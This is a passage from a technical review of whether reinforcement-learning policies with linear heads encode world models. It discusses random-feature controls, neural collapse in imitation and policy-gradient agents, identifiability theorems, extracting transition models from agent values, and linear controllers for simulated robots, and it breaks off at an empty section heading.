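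Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) got a similar result with a different method in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*. They hid most of the real frames from an agent and had a second network fill the gaps, training both only for reward. They then froze the second network and trained a linear driving policy on its hidden layer alone. With the better networks, the policy scored about 800 on average. This is a less clean control than random weights, because the gap-filling network had learned to predict some of what was coming, including turns.

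Outside CarRacing, untrained memory networks often work, but a linear readout may not be enough. Matsuki (2022), in *Deep Q-network using reservoir computing with multi-layered readout*, found that a multilayer readout learned better than the usual linear one on four classic control tasks that require memory. Wang and colleagues tested untrained memory networks much more widely in October 2026. In seven simulated robot tasks that hid either velocities or positions, agents with two kinds of untrained recurrent network earned 95% and 92% of the return of their trained counterparts. But these agents had trained nonlinear layers after the recurrent units, and a nonlinear readout. When the layers after the recurrent units were random too, performance on a set of 18 memory tasks fell noticeably. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which agents with untrained recurrent networks failed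 at tasks that required counting. An exact count is harder to recover from a fading trace of the past than a velocity is.

### The Doom agent and its learned simulator

The best evidence that Ha and Schmidhuber's recurrent network learned something about its world comes from their other experiment, in which a player in the game Doom dodges fireballs. They trained the network to predict the next code and whether the player would die. They then evolved the controller entirely inside the network's simulation of the game, feeding each predicted code back in as the next observation. In the real game, the agent survived an average of 1,092 ± 556 time steps over 100 trials, and 750 counts as solving the task.

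An untrained network could hardly have served as the simulator, because its predicted codes would bear no relation to the game and a controller would have no fireballs to practise on. The evidence for learned dynamics comes from using the network's predictions as a simulator, an approach taken much further since in agents such as DreamerV3. The controller's linearity adds nothing to that evidence. A linear controller on Chang and Futagami's random features also solved the Doom task, surviving for 922 ± 450 steps, but it was trained in the real game.

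Successful training inside a model does not prove that the model is accurate. Freeman and colleagues give the example of balancing a pole on a cart. Near the upright position, the physics is approximately linear and can be described by a single matrix. If one replaces that matrix with a random one and works out a linear controller that would balance a pole under those dynamics, the controller also balances the real pole for many choices of matrix.

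In the Doom experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how much randomness the simulator added to its predictions. With very little randomness, the simulated monsters never fired, and controllers survived for nearly the full 2,100 steps. In the real game, those controllers lasted 193 steps on average, slightly fewer than a player that moves at random.

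## Robot imitation and policy-gradient agents: what training leaves in the last hidden layer

Unlike Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, most policy networks learn their hidden layers and their linear head together. Gradient descent then adapts the last hidden layer to the head, and that layer may lose information the head doesn't need.

### How much of the state a policy needs

Ni and colleagues rank encoders by how finely they must distinguish one situation from another. An encoder may give two histories of observations and actions the same latent state only if they agree in certain respects, and there are four versions of the requirement, from the weakest to the strictest:

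1. Enough to choose the action: both histories have the same optimal action.
2. Enough for the optimal values: every action has the same optimal value in both histories.
3. Enough to predict reward and the next latent state: for every action, both histories have the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next latent state.
4. Enough to predict observations: for every action, both histories have the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next observation. The encoder must also be able to update the latent state from the action and the new observation alone.

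An encoder that satisfies one of these conditions also satisfies every condition above it in the list. If the latent state predicts the next observation, the update rule uses that prediction to predict the next latent state. Rewards and next latent states, chained over future steps, determine the optimal values, and the optimal action is the one with the highest value.

The reverse does not hold, as an example with two states shows. Suppose a robot is in room A or room B, and the encoder maps both rooms to the same latent state. The robot can press a red button, which gives no reward and ends the episode, or a green button. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward.

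| Green button in room A | Green button in room B | What the shared latent state is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 and ends the episode | Pays 10 and ends the episode | The best action |
| Pays 1 and ends the episode | Pays 0 and leads to room C, where any button pays 2 and ends the episode | The best action and the optimal values |
| Pays 1, then a blue screen ends the episode | Pays 1, then a yellow screen ends the episode | Everything except the next observation |

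In the second row, green is worth 1 in both rooms, because half of 2 is 1. But the reward comes immediately in A and one step later in B, so the shared latent state can't predict the reward. In the third row, the encoder also gives the two screens the same latent state. That state can predict the next latent state but not the colour of the screen.

These conditions concern only what information the latent state contains. "Enough to predict" means only that some function of the latent state could make the prediction. In a fully observed environment, a network that copies its observation into the latent state satisfies all four conditions, even if no part of the network computes what happens next.

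Training a policy end to end asks only for the first condition, and training a value function asks for the second. To reach the third, a designer can add an objective for predicting the next latent state $z'$. Ni and colleagues prove that the expected reward then needs no training of its own, because it follows from the optimal values $Q$ and the discount factor $\gamma$:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid z, a] = Q(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Bigr].$$

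A world model in the agent is not enough. Ni and colleagues point out that in classic model-based methods the policy and value networks often share no layers with the learned model, so the value network still only has to satisfy the second condition.

Separately trained networks seem to specialise along these lines. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin and McInroe (2025) compared the policy's representation with that of the critic, the network that estimates value. When the two were separate, the policy's representation tended to focus on action-relevant information, and the critic's specialised in value and dynamics.

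All of this sets a minimum for what the last hidden layer must contain. The layer may contain more, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Imitation policies whose last layer shrinks to the action

In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024), Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues trained networks to imitate expert controllers of three simulated robots. Swimmer is a chain of three segments with two motors, Reacher is an arm with two joints, and Hopper is a one-legged robot with three motors. The networks take measured positions, angles and velocities as input and output a torque for each motor. Each has three hidden layers of 256 units and a linear last layer.

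During training, the 256-dimensional hidden vectors flattened into a subspace with as many dimensions as there are torques: two for Swimmer and Reacher, and three for Hopper. Andriopoulos and colleagues named this neural regression collapse. Its definition has three parts, where $n$ is the number of action components:

- The last-layer vectors lie in the span of their first $n$ principal components, the directions in which they vary most.
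- They also lie in the span of the $n$ rows of the head's matrix $W$.
- The relative lengths of those rows, and the angles between them, take a specific form that depends on the covariance of the expert's actions. If the action components are uncorrelated, the rows are perpendicular.

In practice, training only approaches these conditions. For the second one, Andriopoulos and colleagues scale each of the $M$ hidden vectors to length one, written $\tilde h_i$, and check that the average squared part outside the span goes to zero:

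$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl\|\tilde h_i - \mathrm{proj}(\tilde h_i \mid W^\top)\bigr\|^2 \to 0.$$

For Swimmer, this means that the 254 directions that are invisible to the head end up almost empty. If they were completely empty, one could compute the hidden vector from the torques $\hat a = Wh + b$ alone:

$$h = W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1}(\hat a - b).$$

The policy would be linear in its latent state because the latent state was a linear function of the action. The gridworld proof used a hand-built latent state of this kind to show that the claim of linearity is trivial, and here training comes close to producing one.

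Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, estimated how many independent numbers it takes to describe the data. Swimmer's input has eight entries, but the states that the expert visits can be described with about four numbers, and the torques with two. A layer that has collapsed to two dimensions therefore can't hold all four numbers that describe the state.

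The same collapse occurred in a much larger network that learned to drive from 600,000 camera images in a simulator. Its last hidden layer had 512 units, and the vectors collapsed to two dimensions, one each for speed and steering. However, the robot networks trained for far longer than usual. The Reacher network went through its 1,000 examples 1.5 million times, so an ordinary run may stop well before the collapse is complete.

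### The role of weight decay

Collapse depends heavily on weight decay. Andriopoulos and colleagues explain why with a simplified model in which the hidden vectors $h_i$ are free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any vector at all. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_i \|Wh_i + b - y_i\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2M}\sum_i \|h_i\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the expert's action and the two $\lambda$s set the strength of the penalties.

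Each hidden vector is the sum of a part $p_i$ in the row space of the head's weight matrix $W$ and a perpendicular part $q_i$. The prediction error depends only on $p_i$, because $Wq_i = 0$. But the penalty on hidden vectors is proportional to $\|p_i\|^2 + \|q_i\|^2$, so any nonzero $q_i$ raises the loss without improving the prediction. The best solution therefore has $q_i = 0$ for any positive $\lambda_H$. If both penalties are zero, $q_i$ can be anything, and could even encode a complete map of the environment.

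In practice, weight decay penalises weights directly and activations only indirectly, but the experiments show a similar jump. A small amount of weight decay was enough to produce collapse. Without it, there was only a weak tendency to collapse, which Andriopoulos and colleagues attribute to gradient descent's bias towards solutions with small norms.

Dong and colleagues varied weight decay on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot controlled by six torques. The second column of the table gives the average share of a hidden vector's squared distance from the mean that falls outside the six main directions.

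| Weight decay | Share outside the six main directions | Intrinsic dimension of the last layer | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.1% | 7.9 | 0.281 |
| 0.0001 | 16.6% | 7.9 | 0.265 |
| 0.001 | 3.4% | 6.2 | 0.352 |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 3.9 | 0.574 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 3.5 | 0.703 |

Intrinsic dimension can reveal losses that principal components miss. A curve that winds through a plane needs two principal components, but one number is enough to locate a point on it. Dong and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. The expert's six torques have an intrinsic dimension of 5.3. With the strongest weight decay, the last layer's is only 3.5, so it has lost part of the action as well as the rest of the state.

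The estimates are rough. A ReLU network cannot raise the dimension of its input, yet the 7.9 in the first row exceeds the 6.6 that Dong and colleagues estimate for HalfCheetah's input.

Developers usually keep the policy that works best, and its last layer may well have mostly collapsed. The policy with the lowest test error in the table has not collapsed, and Dong and colleagues conclude that collapse harms imitation. But their results differ for a similar robot controlled from camera images. With no weight decay, 65% of the squared length lay outside the six main directions, and the policy scored 29 out of 100. The best policy used some weight decay and scored 55, with only 2% outside. Still stronger weight decay lowered the score to 14.

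In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) are more optimistic about collapse, partly because their collapsed models had similar errors on training and test data. That result is compatible with a network having lost part of the action, because such a network can do equally badly on both. They also found that excessive weight decay hurts prediction.

Dong and colleagues found that strong dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and greater depth, like weight decay, push networks towards collapse, while mild dropout can prevent it. Networks trained on two difficult tasks collapsed without any weight decay. In one of these tasks, a robotic hand moves a ball using 30 action components.

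In the ball-moving task, though, a collapsed layer could still hold the whole state, because the intrinsic dimension is about 7 for the inputs and 20 for the actions. Collapse forces a layer to discard state only if describing the state takes more numbers than describing the action.

### Collapse below the last layer

Rangamani and Unal looked for collapse at every depth. They trained eight-layer networks on Swimmer, Reacher and Hopper and measured four things at each layer:

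- the share of the variance outside the main $n$ directions
- how closely the geometry of the activations matches that of the target actions
- how well the main directions line up with the ones that the layer's weights read
- how accurately a linear map from the layer predicts the action

The paper found a first collapsed layer some way before the output, and from that layer on the conditions all held at once. It defines a collapsed layer as one that "exclusively contains information about the target", and for a policy the target is the action.

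From the first collapsed layer onward, the linear map in the last measurement predicted the action about as well as the whole network did. These policies are therefore approximately linear in the latent state at several layers. For the earlier of these layers, this is an empirical finding, since nonlinear layers still lie between them and the output. One explanation is that the network has already worked out the action by then, and the remaining layers do little more than pass it on. This is simpler than supposing that the network has a well-organised model of the robot.

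### Action collapse under policy gradients

When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, the last layer can shrink even further. Papyan and colleagues found in 2020 that image classifiers trained long enough map all images of a class to nearly the same last-layer vector. They called this neural collapse. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitate Optimal Policy*, looked for the same pattern in agents trained by policy gradients.

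They define action collapse as follows. The hidden vectors of all states with the same optimal action converge to a single point. The points for the $K$ actions, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and are spread as far apart as possible, so that the cosine of the angle between any two is

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

The rows of the head's matrix take on the same arrangement, called a simplex equiangular tight frame. With three actions the vectors are 120 degrees apart, and with four they point to the corners of a tetrahedron.

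A fully collapsed layer keeps only the information needed to satisfy the first of Ni and colleagues' conditions. With four actions, it holds at most two bits, and a probe could return only one answer per action, as in the gridworld's network B.

Zhou and colleagues first trained an agent on an idealised cliff-walking task, a small grid with at most 12 states. They set it up so that the agent explored every state, each of the four actions was optimal in equally many states, and all states came up equally often. Action collapse appeared clearly in this task, and it also appeared in a version of CarRacing with discrete actions. Zhou and colleagues describe their idealised conditions as necessary, but CarRacing's random tracks rule out full exploration, so perhaps not all of the conditions are necessary.

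Ha and Schmidhuber's agent played the same game with a policy that was linear in features detailed enough to roughly reconstruct each frame, whereas the collapsed agent's policy is linear in a code for the chosen action. Because both policies are linear, they can be told apart only by examining their features.

Action collapse did not appear in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to incomplete exploration and the uneven frequency of states and actions, and they expect action collapse to be absent from other realistic environments too. Their evidence comes from the weights of the head, because they considered the average hidden vectors ill-defined in these games. It shows that the symmetrical arrangement is missing, but the hidden vectors might still cluster by action in a less regular pattern.

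They then fixed the head in the symmetrical arrangement and trained only the layers before it. In a simplified model that limits the length of the hidden vectors, they proved that each state's best hidden vector points in the same direction as the weights for its optimal action, no matter how unevenly the states occur. In Breakout and Pong, the average hidden vectors moved towards equal angles. The fixed head usually improved scores, although the final score fell by 31% in one Q\*bert experiment. In one Pong experiment, the score rose from 19.8 to 20.9, where 21 is a perfect game. An agent can apparently play Pong almost perfectly even when its design pushes the last hidden layer towards encoding only the action.

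### Why the last layer is a poor place to look for the state

None of these studies tested for a world model, so this is an inference. The policy is guaranteed to be linear in the last hidden layer, but where collapse occurs, that layer is also the most likely to have dropped the parts of the state that don't affect the current action. In a plain feedforward network, each layer is a function of the one before it, so the last layer can't hold more information about the input than an earlier one, and in a collapsed network it may hold little besides the action.

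The inference applies only to networks that have collapsed, and many have not. A network may not collapse if weight decay is absent or too weak, or if training stops early. The last hidden layer may also feed a value head or, in a recurrent agent, the next time step. Complete action collapse would force a value head to give the same value to every state with the same optimal action, so the value loss would work against collapse.

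Even a strongly collapsed layer can retain some of the state. Collapse is measured by variance, and a direction that holds 0.1% of the squared length still has about 3% of the length. If a robot's velocity is encoded there without much noise, a linear probe can recover it with large weights. Measuring how much of the hidden vector lies outside the span of the rows of $W$ is a quick first check, but it doesn't replace a probe.

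Earlier layers are a better place to look for a world model. The networks that Rangamani and Unal trained had layers before the first collapsed one, and those layers must carry whatever the network needs to compute the action, which for a robot may include velocities and joint angles. So even if a probe can't recover velocity from the last hidden layer, the network may have encoded it a few layers earlier, used it to compute the torque, and then discarded it.

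## Classifiers that recover hidden factors: when a linear head does carry information

Saying that a policy is linear in its last hidden layer is uninformative because that layer can hold anything that produces the right scores. But how much the layer can vary depends on the size of the head. If a network has more outputs than hidden units, its scores can determine the whole hidden vector up to a change of coordinates, and the proof depends on the head being linear. Under further assumptions about the data, a classifier with a linear head must also encode the true factors behind its inputs linearly. These two theorems are the best reason to think a linear head carries information about the hidden layer.

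### Two networks with the same scores

The idea goes back to Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, who proved it for a family of models that includes image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. Lee and Kondor give a version for plain linear heads. Take two networks with $d$ units each in the last hidden layer, hidden vectors $h(x)$ and $h'(x)$ for an input $x$, and heads $W$ and $W'$ without biases. The theorem has three conditions:

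- Both networks give the same scores for every input, so $W'h'(x) = Wh(x)$.
- The vectors $h(x)$ span all $d$ dimensions.
- Both heads have rank $d$, which means that no direction is invisible to them.

Then there is exactly one invertible matrix $A$ such that, for every input,

$$h'(x) = A\,h(x), \qquad W' = WA^{-1}.$$

The proof uses $d$ outputs whose rows in $W$ are linearly independent. Let $V$ be the square matrix of those rows, and let $V'$ be the matrix of the rows for the same outputs in $W'$. Equal scores mean that $V'h'(x) = Vh(x)$. If some nontrivial combination of the rows of $V'$ were zero, the same combination of scores would be zero for every input. Because the vectors $h(x)$ span the space, the same combination of the rows of $V$ would then be zero, which contradicts their independence. So $V'$ is invertible, and $A = V'^{-1}V$. The relation between the heads follows because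 $W'A$ and $W$ agree on the vectors $h(x)$, which span the space.

Suppose the first network's hidden layer holds a ball's coordinates $x$ and $y$. The second network may hold $x+y$ and $x-y$ instead, but it can't hold $x$ and $y^2$. Any linear probe on one network has a counterpart that works equally well on the other, since the probe's weights can absorb $A$. Lee and Kondor used a related idea to transfer safety monitors from the language model Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labelled examples for Mistral. They aligned only the directions that a set of probes reads.

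A softmax reveals only differences between logits, so the rank condition becomes slightly stricter. There must be $d$ linearly independent differences between rows of the head, which takes at least $d+1$ outputs. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. The heads may also differ by a vector $c$ added to every row,

$$W' = WA^{-1} + \mathbf{1}c^\top,$$

because this raises all the logits for a given input by the same amount. If the heads have biases, the hidden vectors may differ by a constant offset as well, so that $h'(x) = Ah(x) + t$, and the biases make up for the shift.

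Two trained networks never produce exactly the same scores, so Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version. If the average squared distance between the two networks' scores is at most $\varepsilon^2$, some linear map matches their hidden vectors with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$. $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the second head, which is the smallest factor by which the head stretches any direction. GPT-2's head maps about a dozen of its 768 directions to nearly zero, so $\sigma$ must be tiny and the bound very loose.

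Similar probabilities are also a weaker condition than similar scores. If a token's probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion, its log-odds relative to a common token fall by about 7, but the overall distribution hardly changes. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Nielsen and colleagues that a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between two models' next-token distributions, does not guarantee similar last layers.

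Even so, separately trained networks do tend to learn similar last hidden layers. Roeder and colleagues ran a simulation that met all the conditions of their theorem. The networks sorted points in a plane into 18 classes by direction, and their last hidden layer had only two units. When two networks started from different random weights, their last hidden layers were almost exactly linear transformations of each other after training. Roeder and colleagues also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, and the last layers matched better across models than three earlier layers did. These models have different widths, so the original theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. *All or None* (2024) later relaxed both the equal-width requirement and the diversity condition.

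### From another network to the world

The linear-head theorem relates one network to another. Nelson and colleagues call this statistical identifiability, meaning that retraining a model gives the same representation up to a simple transformation. A claim about a world model instead requires what they call structural identifiability, in which the representation matches the factors that generated the data.

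Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove a structural result for ordinary classifiers. Each input $x$ comes from a vector $z$ of hidden factors, such as an object's position and size, and the network learns to predict a class $c$ from $x$ alone. The theorem assumes the following:

1. There are finitely many classes, and each has a vector $v_c$ of length one in $d$ dimensions. Every $d$-dimensional vector is a weighted sum of the $v_c$ with weights that add up to one. This takes at least $d+1$ classes.
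2. All classes are equally likely.
3. The factors $z$ lie on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. Within class $c$ they cluster around $v_c$ in a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart of a round bell curve, with density proportional to $e^{\kappa\, v_c \cdot z}$. The number $\kappa$ sets how tight the clusters are and is the same for every class.
4. The input is $x = g(z)$, where $g$ is continuous and never gives the same input for two different values of $z$. The input therefore determines the factors completely.
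5. The network consists of a continuous encoder with $d$ outputs, as many as $z$ has entries, and a linear head. Training finds the global minimum of the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers.

Under these assumptions, the last hidden layer $h$ is an invertible linear function of $z$.

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted class probabilities equal the true ones. By Bayes' rule, the second and third assumptions make the true log-odds between classes $a$ and $b$ equal to $\kappa(v_a - v_b)\cdot z$. The network's log-odds are $(w_a - w_b)\cdot h$, where $w_a$ is the head's row for class $a$. At the minimum, therefore,

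$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot h = \kappa\,(v_a - v_b)\cdot z \qquad \text{for all } a, b.$$

The differences $v_a - v_b$ span the space, so these equations give $z$ as a linear function of $h$. Both $z$ and $h$ have $d$ entries, and $z$ ranges over a whole sphere, so the function is invertible.

The right-hand side of the equation is linear in $z$ because the third assumption makes the class log-odds linear in the true factors. Because the head is also linear, $h$ is linear in $z$ too. If the true log-odds were instead linear in $d$ nonlinear functions of the factors, the same argument would make $h$ linear in those functions. So a linear head by itself does not determine whether $h$ is linear in position or in, say, the square of position.

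### Simulations and images

Reizinger and colleagues first trained classifiers on simulated data with known factors. With five factors, 100 classes and $\kappa = 10$, a linear map from the hidden layer explained 99.8% of the variance in the factors. The figure fell to 97.2% with ten factors and 82.1% with twenty. With five factors but only ten classes, the map explained 97.5%.

Some of the assumptions mattered little in practice. Recovery was still 99.6% when the factors followed a normal distribution, though it dropped to 85.4% with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. But recovery fell to 65.5% at $\kappa = 50$, where all the assumptions about the data held. The theorem applies to a perfectly trained network, and tight clusters seem to make perfect training hard to achieve.

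The next experiments used DisLib, a set of image collections with known factors. The networks, which had 512 units in the last hidden layer, learned only to classify the object in each image. Reizinger and colleagues then fitted linear decoders for the other factors, leaving out periodic ones such as orientation. The table gives the correlation between decoded and true values for some of these factors.

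| Dataset and factor | Raw pixels | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MPI 3D, horizontal position | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| MPI 3D with real images, vertical position | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Cars 3D, elevation | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Some factors were already nearly linear in the pixels, but most became much easier to decode. The comparison doesn't include an untrained network, so it doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. Including that control changed the interpretation of the CarRacing results.

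The theorem doesn't explain these correlations either. It requires class probabilities that depend on every factor, and an object's position gives no information about whether it is a square or a heart. The network still encoded position, but the linear head doesn't explain why, since it didn't need position to classify the shapes. The result is good news for anyone who hopes to find a map inside a trained network.

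For real photographs, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, in which people marked whether factors such as unusual brightness or texture applied to an image. They fitted linear classifiers to the layer before the head in two networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. For most factors, accuracy was significantly above chance (50%), even after a correction for 85 comparisons. The labels "darker" and "brighter" could also be decoded linearly from untrained networks or raw pixels.

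The ResNet50 did slightly better, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to its larger hidden layer (2,048 units against the transformer's 768). Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, the transformer's head can meet the rank condition but the ResNet50's can't, so that condition doesn't explain why the factors were easy to decode.

### What carries over to policies

A policy network with 512 hidden units and 18 actions can't meet the rank condition. The softmax gives only 17 independent log-odds, so at least 495 dimensions of the hidden layer are unconstrained, as most were in the gridworld example.

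The theorem still applies to the 17 directions that the head uses, but the result is trivial. The coordinates of $h$ along those directions are combinations of the log-odds, and two policies with the same action probabilities have the same log-odds.

A language model that acts as an agent is a better candidate, because its vocabulary is usually much larger than its hidden layer. If its head meets the diversity condition, the last hidden vector is a linear function of the log-odds between tokens, apart from a constant. A linear probe can then read a variable from that layer only if a weighted sum of the log-odds predicts it equally well. So the variables a linear probe can read from the last layer depend only on the model's output probabilities, not on how it computes them. A small policy head imposes no comparable constraint.

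This constraint still doesn't involve the world. Suppose two language-model agents operate a file system and assign the same probability to every token in every context. If one encodes the number of open files linearly in its last layer, so does the other, but the theorem also holds if neither does. Roeder and colleagues point out that random initial weights satisfy the diversity condition with probability one. An untrained language model can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned anything about files.

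Could the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues supply the missing link? Imitation learning fits its form, with the expert's actions as the classes and the true state of the environment as $z$. The assumptions about data then become claims about the expert and the environment, and most of them are hard to satisfy:

- An expert with 18 actions allows at most 17 dimensions of state, and an expert with four actions allows three.
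- The observation must determine the state, which rules out a single video frame if the state includes velocity.
- All actions must be equally common. (A bias in the head could probably absorb unequal frequencies.)
- The log-odds of the expert's actions must be linear in the state.

The last of these assumptions matters most. The gridworld agent that goes right along one row and left along the next violates it. For policies, the theorem roughly implies that a network will encode the state linearly if it perfectly imitates an expert whose own policy is linear in the state. Applying this result requires separate evidence that the expert's policy is linear in the state, because the imitator's architecture can't establish it. Competent experts also rarely deviate from their preferred action. In the theorem this corresponds to a large $\kappa$, which gave the worst recovery in the simulations.

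The linear-head theorem covers only the last hidden layer, and the state may well be in an earlier one. Nelson and colleagues prove a version for earlier layers. If a network's outputs are identifiable and the layers after a given point nearly preserve distances, training determines the activations at that point up to a rotation, reflection or shift, plus a small error. A policy network that collapses onto its actions severely distorts distances because it maps many different states to almost the same vector, so the guarantee is weakest at the earlier layers where the state is likely to be.

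More varied behaviour might satisfy the spanning condition on the class vectors where a short list of actions can't. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this condition to reinforcement learning and relies on the diversity of an agent's policies to satisfy it.

### Recovering transitions from choices or values

A world model also needs a rule for how the state changes, and neither theorem covers such a rule. Other results show how to recover the environment's transition probabilities from an agent's choices or value estimates over many goals, but they don't rely on the form of the head.

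Richens and colleagues assume a finite, fully observed environment with at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. They also assume that the agent acts deterministically and that, for every goal with up to $n$ successive sub-goals, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to some partially observed worlds, and requires only goals with two sub-goals. Nothing is recoverable, though, if all states look the same. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) starts from an agent's policy, its action values for a set of goals and the reward for each goal. If the environment is finite and fully observed and the values are accurate,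 one goal is enough to recover deterministic transitions for almost any reward function. Random transitions generally require as many goals as there are states.

Richens and colleagues bound the error in the recovered probability $\hat P$ of a transition whose true probability is $P$:

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an agent comes within 10% of the best success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error in the recovered probability is at most 7.5 percentage points for a transition with probability one half. The guarantee is weaker for rare transitions, where the error can be large relative to $P$. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer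 goals.

The method of Letcher and colleagues rests on the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is the average value of where it leads:

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,M(s',g).$$

Here $M(s',g)$ is the reward for reaching state $s'$ under goal $g$ plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Suppose an action leads to either cell A or cell B, and that for some goal $M$ is 8 in A and 4 in B. If the agent values the action at 7, the action must lead to A three times out of four. If A and B are equally far from the goal, $M$ is the same in both, so the probabilities can't be recovered from that goal alone, but they can be recovered by adding a second goal that is closer to A than to B.

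Each goal thus adds one linear equation in the same unknown probabilities. A rank condition determines whether the equations have a unique solution, much as in the linear-head theorem. Here, though, the matrix has a row for each goal and a column for each possible next state, and the unknowns describe the environment rather than another network's activations.

Letcher and colleagues tested the method on agents with far fewer goals than the theory requires. One agent learned to move the fingertip of Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, to four positions. The transition model extracted from its values had a normalised squared error of only 0.00012. A policy trained entirely inside that model did almost as well as possible at goals the agent had never trained on, including reaching a target velocity.

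The extracted model was surprisingly accurate, given that the agent's values had a normalised error of 0.57. The extraction method trains a separate model until it is consistent with the agent's values and the known rewards, so the form of that model may have helped. But across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of $-0.98$ between an agent's return and the model's error. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, one agent learned position goals and another learned velocity goals, and their extracted models were nearly identical.

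This is much stronger evidence about dynamics than a linear head can provide, but it concerns the information in an agent's behaviour or values. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The recovered rule also does not have to be linear. The true dynamics of Reacher and MountainCar are both nonlinear, and the extraction method would solve exactly the same equations for an agent with the same values, policy and rewards but a nonlinear head.

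## Balancing and walking: policies linear in measured physical state

The gridworld example showed that a policy claimed to be linear may not be linear in variables chosen in advance. For simulated robots, the physics simulator determines those variables because it computes every joint angle and velocity. In 2017 and 2018, two groups got simulated robots to walk by feeding these measurements into a linear map with no hidden layer.

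### Linear controllers for simulated robots

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, used six tasks that had become standard tests for deep reinforcement learning. Besides Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the robots were a two-legged walker, a four-legged ant and a humanoid, and the aim was to move forward. The policy receives a list $s_t$ of joint positions, joint velocities and, in some tasks, information about contacts. It draws the motor torques from a Gaussian whose mean is linear in that list:

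$$a_t \sim \mathcal{N}(Ws_t + b,\ \sigma).$$

A policy-gradient method adjusted $W$, $b$ and $\sigma$. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) used random search instead of policy gradients. Their search starts with a weight matrix of zeros. It runs the robot once with a small random matrix added to the weights and once with the same matrix subtracted from them. After trying many random matrices, it moves the weights towards the changes that earned more reward.

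| Task | Linear, policy gradient | Linear, random search (best result) | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,909 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,722 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 11,389 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 5,146 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 11,600 | 6,482 |

Others had publicly posted the network scores, which are for networks trained with TRPO, a popular method at the time. The first column uses the mean action, and those scores are 1% to 14% lower with the random noise left in. The random-search scores are higher than a typical run would give, because each is the best result over three random seeds and every setting that Mania and colleagues tried.

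Some of these scores are also weaker evidence of walking than they seem. The Humanoid task gives 5 points per time step just for not falling, so a humanoid that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps scores almost 5,000. When Mania and colleagues left this bonus in during training, their search found policies that stood still, so they trained without it. Linear policies were not the best available on every task. After 10 million time steps on HalfCheetah, random search had reached 5,024, while a network trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer method, had reached about 11,500.

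On Humanoid, the search worked only after Mania and colleagues normalised the inputs. They subtracted from each measurement its average so far and divided by its standard deviation:

$$a = M D^{-1}(s - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ holds the averages and the diagonal matrix $D$ the standard deviations. Once training ends and these are fixed, the action is still a linear function of $s$ plus a constant. Normalisation therefore adds hardly anything to what the policy can express, but it makes good policies easier to find. If one measurement ranges from 90 to 100 and another from $-1$ to 1, the same small change to a weight has a far larger effect on the action through the first. So a failed search doesn't prove that no linear policy exists.

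Success also depended on the random seed. Mania and colleagues repeated the training with 100 seeds per task, and about 70% of the runs succeeded on most tasks, but only 20% did on Walker. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, a 2026 paper on linear controllers for animated characters, reports unrealistic high-frequency leg motions in this earlier work.

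### A finding about the tasks

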